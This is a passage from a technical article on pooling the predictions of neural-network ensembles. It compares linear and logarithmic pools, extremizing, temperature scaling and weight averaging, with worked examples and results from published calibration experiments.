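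Suppose that half of all training runs gave yes a probability of 0.99 and half gave it 0.60. As members were added, the logarithmic pool would approach 0.924 and the linear pool 0.795. The linear pool would have the higher log loss if the answer is yes and the lower log loss if it is no. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, averaging probabilities reduced the bias and gave a lower log loss than averaging logits.

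### Which pool is more confident

With two members and two possible answers, the logarithmic pool is always at least as confident as the linear pool. The proof uses the sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns log-odds into a probability. It is steepest at zero and flattens symmetrically on both sides.

Let the members' log-odds for yes be $\mu + t$ and $\mu - t$, with $t \ge 0$, and name the answers so that $\mu$ is not negative. The logarithmic pool gives yes a probability of $\sigma(\mu)$, and the linear pool gives it

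$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\mu+t) + \sigma(\mu-t)\right].$$

For any distance $s$, the curve is at least as steep at $\mu - s$ as at $\mu + s$, because $\mu - s$ is at least as close to zero. Going down from $\mu$ to $\mu - t$ therefore loses at least as much probability as going up to $\mu + t$ gains, so the average of the two probabilities is at most $\sigma(\mu)$. The linear pool gives yes at least 0.5, because $\mu + t$ is at least as far above zero as $\mu - t$ can be below it. Both pools favour yes, and the logarithmic pool is at least as confident in it. They are equally confident only if the members agree exactly or their log-odds sum to zero.

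The result extends to any number of members that favour the same one of two answers, since the sigmoid bends downwards everywhere above zero. It can fail when a third member dissents. If three members give yes probabilities of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.018, the linear pool says yes with a confidence of 0.59. Their log-odds are 1.99, 1.99 and −4.00, which almost cancel, so the logarithmic pool gives 0.50. (The exact figure is 0.499, and its answer is therefore no.)

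With more than two answers, the logarithmic pool can be more confident than any of its members. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, while another gives 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. The geometric means are 0.50, 0.07 and 0.07, so the pool's confidence is 0.50/0.64, or 0.78. The second and third answers have low geometric means because each gets a probability of only 0.01 from one of the models. The linear pool's confidence is 0.50. This cannot happen with two answers, because the mean of the members' log-odds never exceeds the largest of them.

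With more than two possible answers, the logarithmic pool can also be less confident than the linear pool, even with only two members. If one model gives three answers probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the other gives the first answer 0.0001 and splits the rest equally between the other two, the linear pool gives the first answer the highest probability, 0.49. The logarithmic pool gives that answer 0.07 and each of the others 0.47.

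Such cases seem to be uncommon in practice. In *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022) found that averaging logits gave higher average confidence than averaging probabilities on all three of their image test sets.

### The near-veto

In a linear pool of $M$ members, one member can change the probability of an answer by at most $1/M$. Averaging log-odds has no such limit, because a member's log-odds fall without bound as its probability for an answer approaches zero, and they can outweigh those of all the other members combined.

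In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5. The logarithmic pool gives about 0.03, and the linear pool gives 0.25. A single dissenter has to be more extreme to offset a larger group. If four members each give yes a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, a fifth has to give it odds of 1 to 6,561 ($9^4$), a probability of about 0.00015, to bring the logarithmic pool down to 0.5. The linear pool of the same five gives 0.72.

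A member that gives an answer a probability of exactly zero fully vetoes it, because any product containing zero is zero. If every answer gets zero from at least one member, all the geometric means are zero and the pool is undefined. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) avoids this by admitting only members that give every possibility a nonzero probability. A softmax with finite logits meets that condition, apart from rounding, but an answer whose logit is 20 below the top one gets a probability of at most about two in a billion.

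The near-veto helps if the extreme member's forecast is well founded. With the forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5, the logarithmic pool's log loss is 0.03 if the event does not happen and 3.48 if it does, while the linear pool's losses are 0.29 and 1.38. The linear pool does better on average if such events happen more than about 11% of the time. A badly overconfident network therefore does more harm in a logarithmic pool than in a linear one, because its large logits give it more influence than its accuracy justifies.

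### Averaging evidence or adding it up

If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, its evidence adds to its prior log-odds. Let $b$ be the log-odds of yes before anyone has seen evidence. Member $m$ then ends up at $x_m = b + e_m$, where $e_m$ is the strength of its evidence for yes. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the logarithmic pool as the opinion of a hypothetical expert whose evidence has the average strength of everyone's evidence. It then raises the question of why anyone would average evidence instead of adding it.

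If the members' pieces of evidence are independent given the true answer, adding is correct:

$$x = b + \sum_m (x_m - b).$$

This formula gives 0.941 for the two forecasters with independent signals who both say 0.8, while the logarithmic and linear pools both give 0.8. Subtracting $b$ matters whenever the base rate is not 0.5. In the Phoenix example, the formula combines two forecasts of 30% into the correct 62%. Adding their raw log-odds would give 16%, because that counts the low base rate twice.

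If the members share their evidence, adding their logits counts that evidence several times. Suppose five networks learned the same thing from the same data, all give a probability of 0.9, and are right 90% of the time. With a base rate of 0.5, summing the logits gives odds of $9^5$, or 59,049 to 1, which is a confidence of 0.99998. Averaging the logits keeps the confidence at 0.9, which is correct.

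Dietrich and List use this distinction to choose between the two rules. They defend the geometric mean for a group whose members have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. For members with private information, they argue for multiplying the members' probabilities for each outcome, adjusted by a fixed factor for that outcome. They also prove that only rules of this kind give one member's new evidence the same effect whether that member learns it before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. In a logarithmic pool of $M$ equally weighted members, evidence that only one member has seen counts for $1/M$ of its strength.

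### Extremizing

Most groups fall between these two cases, with some evidence shared and some private. Extremizing moves the pooled log-odds away from the base rate by a factor $a$:

$$x = b + a \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (x_m - b).$$

Setting $a = 1$ gives the average (with $b = 0$, it is exactly the logarithmic pool), and $a = M$ gives the sum.

A simple model shows where the right factor lies. Let each member be calibrated and see the truth through normally distributed noise of the same size, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two members' noise. The correct factor is then

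$$a = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}.$$

For five members, the factor is 5 if the noise is independent, 1.67 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1.09 if it is 0.9. When the noise is correlated, each added member raises the factor by less than the one before, and at a correlation of 0.5 the factor never reaches 2. As with the beta-transformed pool, people choose $a$ using past questions with known answers.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) multiplied the log-odds of the mean or median probability by a factor, taking 0.5 as the starting point. They used forecasts from a tournament on international events, which had 1,973 forecasters in its first year, and chose the factor that gave the lowest Brier score on 80 two-option questions.

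| Forecasters | Aggregate | Best $a$ | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Others | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Their first reason for extremizing is that errors near the ends of the probability scale are lopsided. A forecaster who should say 0.99 can err upwards by at most 0.01 but downwards by much more, which pulls the mean towards 0.5. The median avoids this problem, and the mean of the log-odds arguably does too. The second reason applies to all three averages. Sensible forecasters keep their probabilities closer to 0.5 because they know they lack some of the available information, but the group as a whole lacks less of it. This would explain why experts, who presumably have more of the information already,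 needed smaller factors. The improved scores were measured on the same questions used to choose $a$, so they somewhat overstate the improvement, although leaving out single questions changed the factors little.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, worked with log-odds from the start. Their one-parameter formula outperformed several common ways of combining forecasts in a test with more than 1,300 experts and 69 geopolitical events. Like Lichtendahl and colleagues, Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, start from the base rate instead of 0.5.

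If $b$ is zero, multiplying the averaged logits of neural networks by $a$ is temperature scaling with $T = 1/a$, so fitting a temperature to a logarithmic pool means choosing an extremizing factor. The factors of two or three that suited human forecasters are a poor guide for networks, because networks trained on the same data share far more of their evidence. Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme. Overconfident networks also need a factor below 1.

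### Updating and merging

Another way to choose a pool is to list the properties it should have and find out which formulas have them. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the classic work that takes this approach. The main argument for the logarithmic pool concerns how it handles new evidence, while the one for the linear pool concerns how it handles merging outcomes.

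Suppose two forecasters give yes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and both then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the answer is no as if it is yes. If they update first, their probabilities become 0.5 and 0.1, and the linear pool of these is 0.30. If they pool first, the linear pool is 0.70, and updating then reduces this to 0.21. The logarithmic pool gives 0.25 in either order. A pool for which the order makes no difference is called externally Bayesian.

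The logarithmic pool has this property because its weights add up to 1. Evidence multiplies each member's probability for answer $k$ by the same number $L_k$, so it multiplies their geometric mean by $L_k$ too. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) points out that a plain product of the probabilities lacks the property, because it counts the shared evidence once per member. An extremized pool with $a$ above 1 lacks it for a similar reason. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions only the logarithmic pool has the property. Dietrich and List note that without extra conditions some other pools have it too, such as those whose weights vary with the opinions, and they find the extra conditions technical and not compelling in themselves.

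Ruling out answers is a special case of updating. A developer who wants a language model to choose among A, B, C and D can discard all other tokens and rescale the four probabilities that remain. With a logarithmic pool, the result is the same whether the developer does this before or after averaging. With a linear pool, the result can differ, because a member that put most of its probability on other tokens has less influence if the developer discards those tokens after averaging.

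Merging outcomes has opposite effects on the two pools. Suppose a language model can answer "Yes", "yes" or "No", and the first two mean the same thing.

| | "Yes" | "yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Second model | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Linear pool | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.686 |

Both models put 0.65 on an affirmative answer, and so does the linear pool, whether the developer adds the two spellings together before or after averaging. The logarithmic pool also gives 0.65 if the developer adds them first. If the developer averages the three tokens first, the affirmative total is only 0.31 and "no" gets 0.69. The two models differ only in which capitalization they favor, but each gives the other's spelling a probability near zero, which sharply lowers the pooled probability of both spellings.

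Dietrich and List report a theorem, due to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, that supports the linear pool. If there are at least three outcomes, the linear pool is the only one that returns the members' opinion when they all agree and makes the probability of any event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List doubt that the second condition is always reasonable. There is no obvious reason, for instance, why a group's probability for "snow or wind" should ignore what its members think about snow and wind separately.

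The argument from updating is also limited, because it assumes that all members receive the same new evidence. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out that it does not apply to models that learn from different data. *LLM-Prior* (2025) nevertheless relies on it to recommend the logarithmic pool for combining probability distributions that language models produce from separate local contexts. With this pool, updating on new shared evidence before or after pooling gives the same result, but if the local contexts contain independent evidence, the pool gives that evidence too little weight.

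The only formula with both properties is the trivial one of adopting a single member's opinion. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, objected to judging pools by such tests. They argued that a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief and so does not have to behave like one.

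## Experiments that average the outputs of trained classifiers

Hansen and Salamon wrote about neural-network ensembles in 1990, but the version in common use dates from 2017, when Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles as a simple way to estimate uncertainty. According to *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025), developers usually produce the members of an ensemble by training one architecture several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Most of the members' disagreement comes from the starting weights.

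Several early studies reported that such ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than single networks. Some researchers treated temperature scaling as a rival method, but Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that a temperature fitted on ordinary data leaves a network poorly calibrated once the data change. Many researchers came to believe that averaging improves calibration in general.

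Rahaman and Thiery attribute this belief to the networks used in the early tests. Almost every study used moderately overconfident networks, so averaging lowered their confidence towards their accuracy.

Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, trained ten networks on each of seven simulated datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a column will buckle or where a crack will run. Plain averaging lowered both the error rate and the ECE on all seven, so the individual networks were probably overconfident. Temperature scaling helped on only some of the datasets.

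Most experiments on output averaging use small labelled image sets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each image has one known right answer, the examples used to fit a temperature usually come from the same source as the test images, and the averaged models usually differ only by random seed. These experiments can show whether averaging raises or lowers confidence and whether a correction works under good conditions, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is for models from different developers or for questions without known answers.

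### The same networks before and after calibration

Rahaman and Thiery trained ResNets on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. They averaged the networks' probabilities once without adjusting them and once after fitting a separate temperature to each network. In a third version, they averaged first and then fitted one temperature to the result.

| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
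|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble of unscaled members | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Members, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of scaled members | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Averaging cut the ECE of the overconfident members by two fifths, but it raised the ECE of the nearly calibrated ones sixfold. (The Brier scores here add up squared errors over all 100 classes, so they are not comparable with scores for yes-or-no questions.)

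The figures fit the proved relation $C - A = (c - a) - d - g$, in which the pool's overconfidence $C - A$ equals the members' overconfidence $c - a$ minus the confidence lost $d$ and the accuracy gained $g$. The accuracy gain is 7.6 points in every version. The scaled members had an ECE of 2.1%, so they were overconfident by at most 2.1 points overall, and their pool had to be underconfident by at least 5.5. The pool's measured ECE of 13.2% is well above that minimum. If all of it is underconfidence, disagreement between the members lowered confidence by 3.5 to 7.7 points.

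The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt the apparent success with unscaled members. They were overconfident by at most 9.8 points, so after a 7.6-point gain in accuracy their pool could be overconfident by no more than 2.2 points. That can't explain an ECE of 5.9% by itself, so the pool had probably already become underconfident. The fitted temperatures also suggest this, since in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments the best temperature for the pool was below 1, which raises confidence.

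The pool with the worst calibration still had a much lower log loss than its well-calibrated members, 0.859 compared with 1.07. Choosing a method by ECE alone would have meant using a single scaled network and losing 7.6 points of accuracy.

### Mixup and the number of members

Modern training methods can make the members underconfident before any averaging. Mixup, for example, blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog", so training pushes the network less toward extreme probabilities.

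On a training set of only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mixup raised a single network's accuracy from 63.7% to 66.5% and cut its ECE from 20.7% to 7.0%. Averaging 30 mixup networks raised accuracy again, to 70.7%, but nearly doubled the ECE, to 13.9%. Rahaman and Thiery found the same pattern on other small training sets:

| Dataset | Images for training and calibration | One network's ECE | Ensemble's ECE | Ensemble's ECE after scaling |
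|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 7.3% | 13.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Diabetic retinopathy (eye scans) | 5,000 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Imagenette (photographs) | 1,000 | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% |

Small ensembles need correction almost as much as large ones, because most of the underconfidence appears with the first few members. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen. Rahaman and Thiery's identity for averaged forecasts helps to explain this. For $M$ members of the same kind, it implies a loss of confidence proportional to $1 - 1/M$, which is 0.75 for four members, 0.875 for eight and 0.93 for fifteen. The identity concerns a signed score for yes-or-no questions, not ECE, but the rises in ECE of 5.1, 6.1 and 6.6 points follow roughly the same proportions.

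Other ways of averaging predictions have the same effect. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off and averages the outputs. On the full CIFAR-100 set with mixup, it raised the ECE from 4.9% to 9.1%. SWAG, which samples several sets of weights from around the end of a training run, raised the ECE from 3.3% to 5.5%.

One response is to change the training. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues describe a method by Wen and colleagues that compares confidence with accuracy after each pass through the data, then applies mixup only where the network is overconfident. The simpler response corrects the pool afterwards.

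### Four orders of scaling and pooling

Rahaman and Thiery compare four procedures, which differ in where the temperature goes and whose errors determine its value.

| Procedure | Prediction | How the temperature is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{softmax}(z_m)$ | No temperature |
| Scale each member, then pool | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{softmax}(z_m/T_m)$ | Each $T_m$ minimises that member's loss |
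| Scale jointly | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{softmax}(z_m/T)$ | One $T$ minimises the pool's loss |
| Pool, then scale | $p_k \propto \bar p_k^{\,1/T}$ | One $T$ minimises the pool's loss |

Joint scaling and scaling after pooling performed about equally well, and both did better than the other two on most datasets and measures. Joint scaling leaves each member slightly overconfident, and averaging then lowers the pool's confidence to about the right level. Replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean did not consistently improve the results.

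The correction depends on labelled examples that the networks did not train on. Fitting the temperature on the training images did not work. Rahaman and Thiery had only 50 held-out examples for CIFAR-10, and the scaled pool's ECE varied with which 50 were chosen (a standard deviation of 2.9 points around a mean of 4.9%).

Wu and Gales ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-100 with four network designs. Their first kind of scaling used a separate temperature for each member, the second used a single temperature for the pool, and the third used six temperatures for the pool, for different levels of confidence.

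| Network | Ensemble accuracy | ECE, unscaled | Members scaled | Pool scaled | Pool scaled with six temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 49.2% | 11.55% | 3.24% | 2.19% | 2.33% |
| DenseNet-100 | 81.3% | 2.54% | 2.08% | 1.83% | 1.31% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.7% | 1.58% | 1.62% | 1.56% | 1.71% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 83.5% | 3.22% | 1.88% | 1.82% | 1.20% |

Scaling the members did far less harm here than in Rahaman and Thiery's experiment, probably because the temperatures were fitted to a different objective. Wu and Gales chose temperatures to minimise ECE, apparently that of the ensemble, while Rahaman and Thiery chose each member's temperature to minimise that member's own log loss. When Wu and Gales calibrated the members individually, the ensembles were again underconfident.

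Six temperatures can raise confidence in one range and lower it in another, and they gave the lowest ECE for two of the four designs. A lower ECE does not always mean better probabilities. For DenseNet-100, scaling the pool with one temperature reduced the ECE from 2.54% to 1.83% but raised the log loss from 0.670 to 0.685. Minimising log loss on the held-out examples, as Rahaman and Thiery did, makes such a rise in log loss less likely.

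Fredsgaard and Schmidt extended the comparison beyond images, with ensembles of four or eight networks for photographs, graphs, tables and news articles. They too prefer joint scaling to individual scaling, though the gains were often modest. On CIFAR-10, scaling each member improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. Joint scaling lowered the ensemble's ECE on the image, tabular and text tasks, but could raise it on the graph task, which had only 4,110 examples. Setting aside 1 to 5% of the data for calibration usually worked best, because a smaller share made the temperature unstable and a larger one left the networks too little training data.

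Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tried calibrating the ensemble during training. Developers usually stop training a network when its loss on held-out data no longer improves. Fredsgaard and Schmidt instead stopped all the members together, when the ensemble's loss no longer improved. Training then ran longer, and the members generally ended up with worse calibration and higher log loss. But the ensemble had a lower error rate and lower log loss, and its ECE improved on three tasks and held steady on the fourth. Temperature scaling afterwards added no significant benefit. Sollich and Krogh had argued in 1995 that members of an ensemble should overfit a little. The proved relation supplies a reason, because averaging lowers confidence and the members need some overconfidence to offset this.

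For members that differ only by random seed, pooling first and then scaling is the sensible default. It requires fitting one temperature and never changes the ensemble's answer. Joint scaling is about as accurate and lets a developer inspect each member's scaled probabilities, but it can change the answer. Suppose three members give yes probabilities of 0.98, 0.30 and 0.30, which average 0.53. A temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.9996, 0.155 and 0.155, which average 0.44, so the ensemble's answer changes from yes to no. Pooling without scaling is defensible when there are no labelled examples to spare and there is good reason to think the members are overconfident. Scaling each member first is most useful when the members are very different from one another.

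### Unlike members and shifted data

A miscalibrated member can worsen an ensemble's accuracy as well as its calibration. Suppose one model predicts yes with 0.99 confidence and another predicts no with 0.80. Their average probability for yes is 0.595, so the ensemble predicts yes. If the first model is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.99, replacing that figure with 0.70 lowers the average to 0.45 and changes the ensemble's prediction to no. Members that differ only by seed tend to be overconfident to a similar degree, so such errors matter less for them.

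Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, paired a standard classifier with one trained to be robust, for instance by discouraging it from relying on features that predict the label only in the training data. They set each model's temperature so that its average confidence matched its accuracy on ordinary data, then averaged the two models' probabilities. Their tests included 11 natural distribution shifts, such as satellite data from a new region, or photographs after training on sketches.

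| Model | Accuracy on ordinary data | Accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Ensemble of the two, each scaled first | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Part of the gain came from calibration. Over these and three other datasets, the ensemble of scaled models was right on 74.7% of shifted data, compared with 73.1% for the same pairs without scaling. Tuning the two models' weights for accuracy on ordinary data gave only 72.1%, presumably because this tuning favours the standard model.

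In the three further datasets, a cue that helps predict the label in training is misleading at test time. In Waterbirds, for example, training photographs mostly show water birds against water and land birds against land, and the test reverses the backgrounds, so the standard model's evidence favors the wrong label. The ensemble did better than the standard model on these datasets but worse than the robust one, as Kumar and colleagues had predicted from a simple model of the problem. Averaging helps when a shift weakens one member's evidence, but it can hurt when the shift makes that evidence misleading.

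The temperatures did not keep the models calibrated after the shift. The standard model's ECE rose from 1.6% on ordinary data to 11.3% on shifted data, and the robust model's from 2.3% to 6.8%, in line with what Ovadia and colleagues had found. In some cases the standard model was more confident but less accurate than the robust one. Scaling the members first can therefore improve the pool's answers, but the pool's confidence must still be corrected separately. A further temperature fitted to the pool can correct its underconfidence on ordinary data, but that temperature may also be wrong on shifted data.

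Rahaman and Thiery got more encouraging results on corrupted images. They trained networks with mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with added random noise. Single networks had an accuracy of 59.4% and an ECE of 6.6%. Averaging raised the accuracy to 64.6% and the ECE to 15.1%, and temperature scaling the averaged predictions lowered the ECE to 1.7%. But the test used only one kind of corruption, and the images still belonged to the ten classes in the training set. In another experiment, the ensembles were more overconfident on test images that were less like anything in the training set, with or without heavy mixup, and a single temperature can't remove that trend.

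Rahaman and Thiery also showed CIFAR-10 ensembles pictures of unfamiliar objects. The median entropy of the predictions was higher for these than for familiar objects, by 0.359 for the unscaled ensemble and 0.521 for the temperature-scaled one. They count the wider gap as better detection of unfamiliar inputs. But temperature scaling mostly stretches the range of entropies and leaves the inputs in much the same order, so a system that flags inputs above a well-chosen entropy threshold may gain little from it.

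### Averaging logits or probabilities

Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues compared the linear and logarithmic pools on the same networks. They trained some ensembles of five networks with strong regularisation, which made the networks underconfident, and others with weak regularisation, which made them overconfident. The Fashion-MNIST dataset in the table contains small pictures of clothing.

| Test set and regularisation | Linear pool: accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Logarithmic pool: accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
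|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strong | 89.5% | 84.3% | 5.23% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 2.47% |
| Fashion-MNIST, strong | 92.7% | 87.9% | 5.15% | 92.6% | 90.2% | 2.86% |
| CIFAR-10, weak | 88.7% | 89.4% | 3.03% | 88.9% | 96.2% | 7.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST, weak | 94.5% | 95.9% | 1.98% | 94.6% | 98.4% | 4.11% |

Accuracy hardly changed. The extra confidence from averaging logits roughly halved the ECE for underconfident networks and more than doubled it for overconfident ones. None of these pools had a fitted temperature. Fitting one could bring either pool's average confidence close to its accuracy, so the table mainly shows which pool needs less correction.

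Adjusting the temperature is less likely to fix the high confidence that averaged logits produce on meaningless inputs. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues tested five Fashion-MNIST networks, each run 100 times with random dropout, on images with so much added noise that almost nothing was recognisable (a standard deviation of 500, on pixel values from 0 to 255). Mean confidence on these images was 51% when probabilities were averaged and 95% when logits were averaged. On clean images that the networks had classified correctly, it was 76% and 84%. With averaged logits, the combination was therefore more confident about noise than about real clothing. Its AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, fell from 85% to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

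Noise can produce very large logits, which dominate a logarithmic pool. The effect varied greatly. With the same method on CIFAR-10, confidence on noise rose only from 28% to 33%. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues recommend averaging probabilities wherever safety depends on telling right answers from wrong ones.

Ensembles whose members differ only in random seed do not show what happens when members have different evidence. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) tested pairs of networks that receive different inputs. In one set-up, each network receives one of two ImageNet photographs of the same kind of object. In another, one network receives the sound of a short clip from the CREMA-D dataset and the other receives a single frame of its video. Burenko and Vetrov varied how much data each network trained on and did not apply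 a temperature.

| Pair of networks | ECE of each | Linear pool's ECE | Logarithmic pool's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 50% of the data each | 11.7%, 11.7% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet, 3% and 97% of the data | 33.4%, 8.3% | 21.6% | 3.1% |
| Audio and video, all the data | 24.3%, 14.1% | 10.1% | 3.2% |
| Audio with 33% of its data, all the video | 29.6%, 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| All the audio, video with 10% of its data | 24.3%, 34.4% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
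| All the audio, video with 33% of its data | 24.3%, 47.4% | 12.8% | 26.0% |

The logarithmic pool did very well in the first three rows, where two errors may have cancelled. Averaging two logits counts independent evidence at half its strength, but if the networks were overconfident, their logits were too large, so the mean could be close to the right value. The last two rows fit the earlier result that a badly miscalibrated member does more harm in a logarithmic pool than in a linear one. The video network had a very high ECE because it was trained on little data, and the linear pool limited its influence.

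The two pools also differed in accuracy. On CREMA-D, averaging logits gave the most accurate ensembles at every size from two to eight members. Averaging probabilities from scaled members came second, and from unscaled members last. Kumar and colleagues, who also combined dissimilar models, found averaged probabilities slightly more reliable than added logits on shifted data. Neither pool is more accurate in general, so anyone choosing between them needs to test both on the models they are combining, then fit a temperature to the better one.

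### Training on averaged logits

In all the ensembles so far, the members were trained separately. Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) made averaging part of training in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*. Their task is to identify speech sounds from magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Each recording is very noisy, so the system combines several of the same sound. A single network processes each recording, and the system averages the resulting logits. Training minimises the log loss of the average, with no separate penalty for the individual predictions.

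With groups of 100 recordings, this method reached 64.1% balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each sound) in distinguishing 39 speech sounds. The winning design from a 2025 competition reached 46.7% on the same data. But the network's confidence on a single recording became almost meaningless. The table compares this network with one that was trained on single recordings and had its probabilities averaged afterwards.

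| Task | One recording: averaged-logit training | One recording: ordinary training | Ten recordings: averaged-logit training | Ten recordings: ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 speech sounds | 0.899 | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.124 |
| Voiced or unvoiced sound | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.185 |
| Ten common words | 0.626 | 0.047 | 0.162 | 0.272 |
| Ten imagined digits | 0.715 | 0.156 | 0.364 | 0.285 |

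The entries are ECEs on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest, 0.899, is hard to reconcile with the average confidence of 0.663 that Özdogan and colleagues report for the network on the same task, because an ECE that comes from overconfidence can't exceed average confidence. Balanced accuracy on single recordings was 0.060, so the true gap between confidence and accuracy is probably nearer 0.6, which is still very large.

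The extreme confidence follows from the training objective. In ordinary training, a recording has little further effect once the network gives the correct answer a high probability. When the loss depends on the average, the network keeps enlarging the logits of easy recordings to make up for hard ones in the same group. The gap between the largest logit and the mean logit became five to about eleven times as large as under ordinary training.

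The theory of pooled evidence suggests a similar factor. If ten recordings carry independent noise, averaging counts each one's evidence at a tenth of its strength. A network can compensate by making each recording's logits up to ten times too large, which makes its confidence about right for the group but far too high for a single recording. That would account for the low group ECE on speech sounds, but the two methods differ in both training and pooling, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either. On imagined digits, however, ordinary training gave both higher accuracy and lower ECE for groups of ten.

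These groups consist of repeated inputs to one network, so the result may not carry over to ensembles of separate networks. According to Özdogan and colleagues, Jeffares and colleagues found in 2023 that deep ensembles perform worse when their members train jointly on an averaged output. When joint training works, the members' confidence is reliable only in groups of the size used in training. A developer who runs the network on a single recording to save time would have to recalibrate it.

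## Experiments that average model weights

A model soup's confidence can't be determined from its members' outputs, so the evidence on soups comes from experiments. Two of these seem to conflict. In a 2022 test, averaging the weights of 20 image classifiers raised accuracy but did not improve calibration. In a 2025 study of language models, averaging the weights of an instruction-tuned model and its base model greatly improved calibration.

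### Why weight averaging works after fine-tuning

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a network that performs much worse than either. Suppose an image classifier has two hidden units. One detects fur and raises the logit for "cat", and the other detects wheels and raises the logit for "car". A second network computes the same function, but with its two units in the opposite order. After averaging, both units detect an equal blend of fur and wheels, and both raise "cat" and "car" equally. The two logits are always the same, so the averaged network gives each answer a probability of 0.5 on every image.

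A layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights arrive at the same one. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network avoid this problem. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) explain that pretraining ties each hidden unit to a role, which fine-tuning largely preserves.

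To check whether two networks can share an average, researchers move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss $\mathcal{L}$ along the way:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2, \qquad \text{barrier} = \max_{\alpha}\mathcal{L}(\theta(\alpha)) - \max\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1), \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\right).$$

The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. Song and Zheng also give a bound for the halfway point:

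$$\mathcal{L}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2)\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\right) \le \frac{\kappa}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where $\kappa$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so the right-hand side is small. The bound limits the damage that averaging can do to the loss, but it doesn't show that averaging helps, and it doesn't separate calibration from accuracy.

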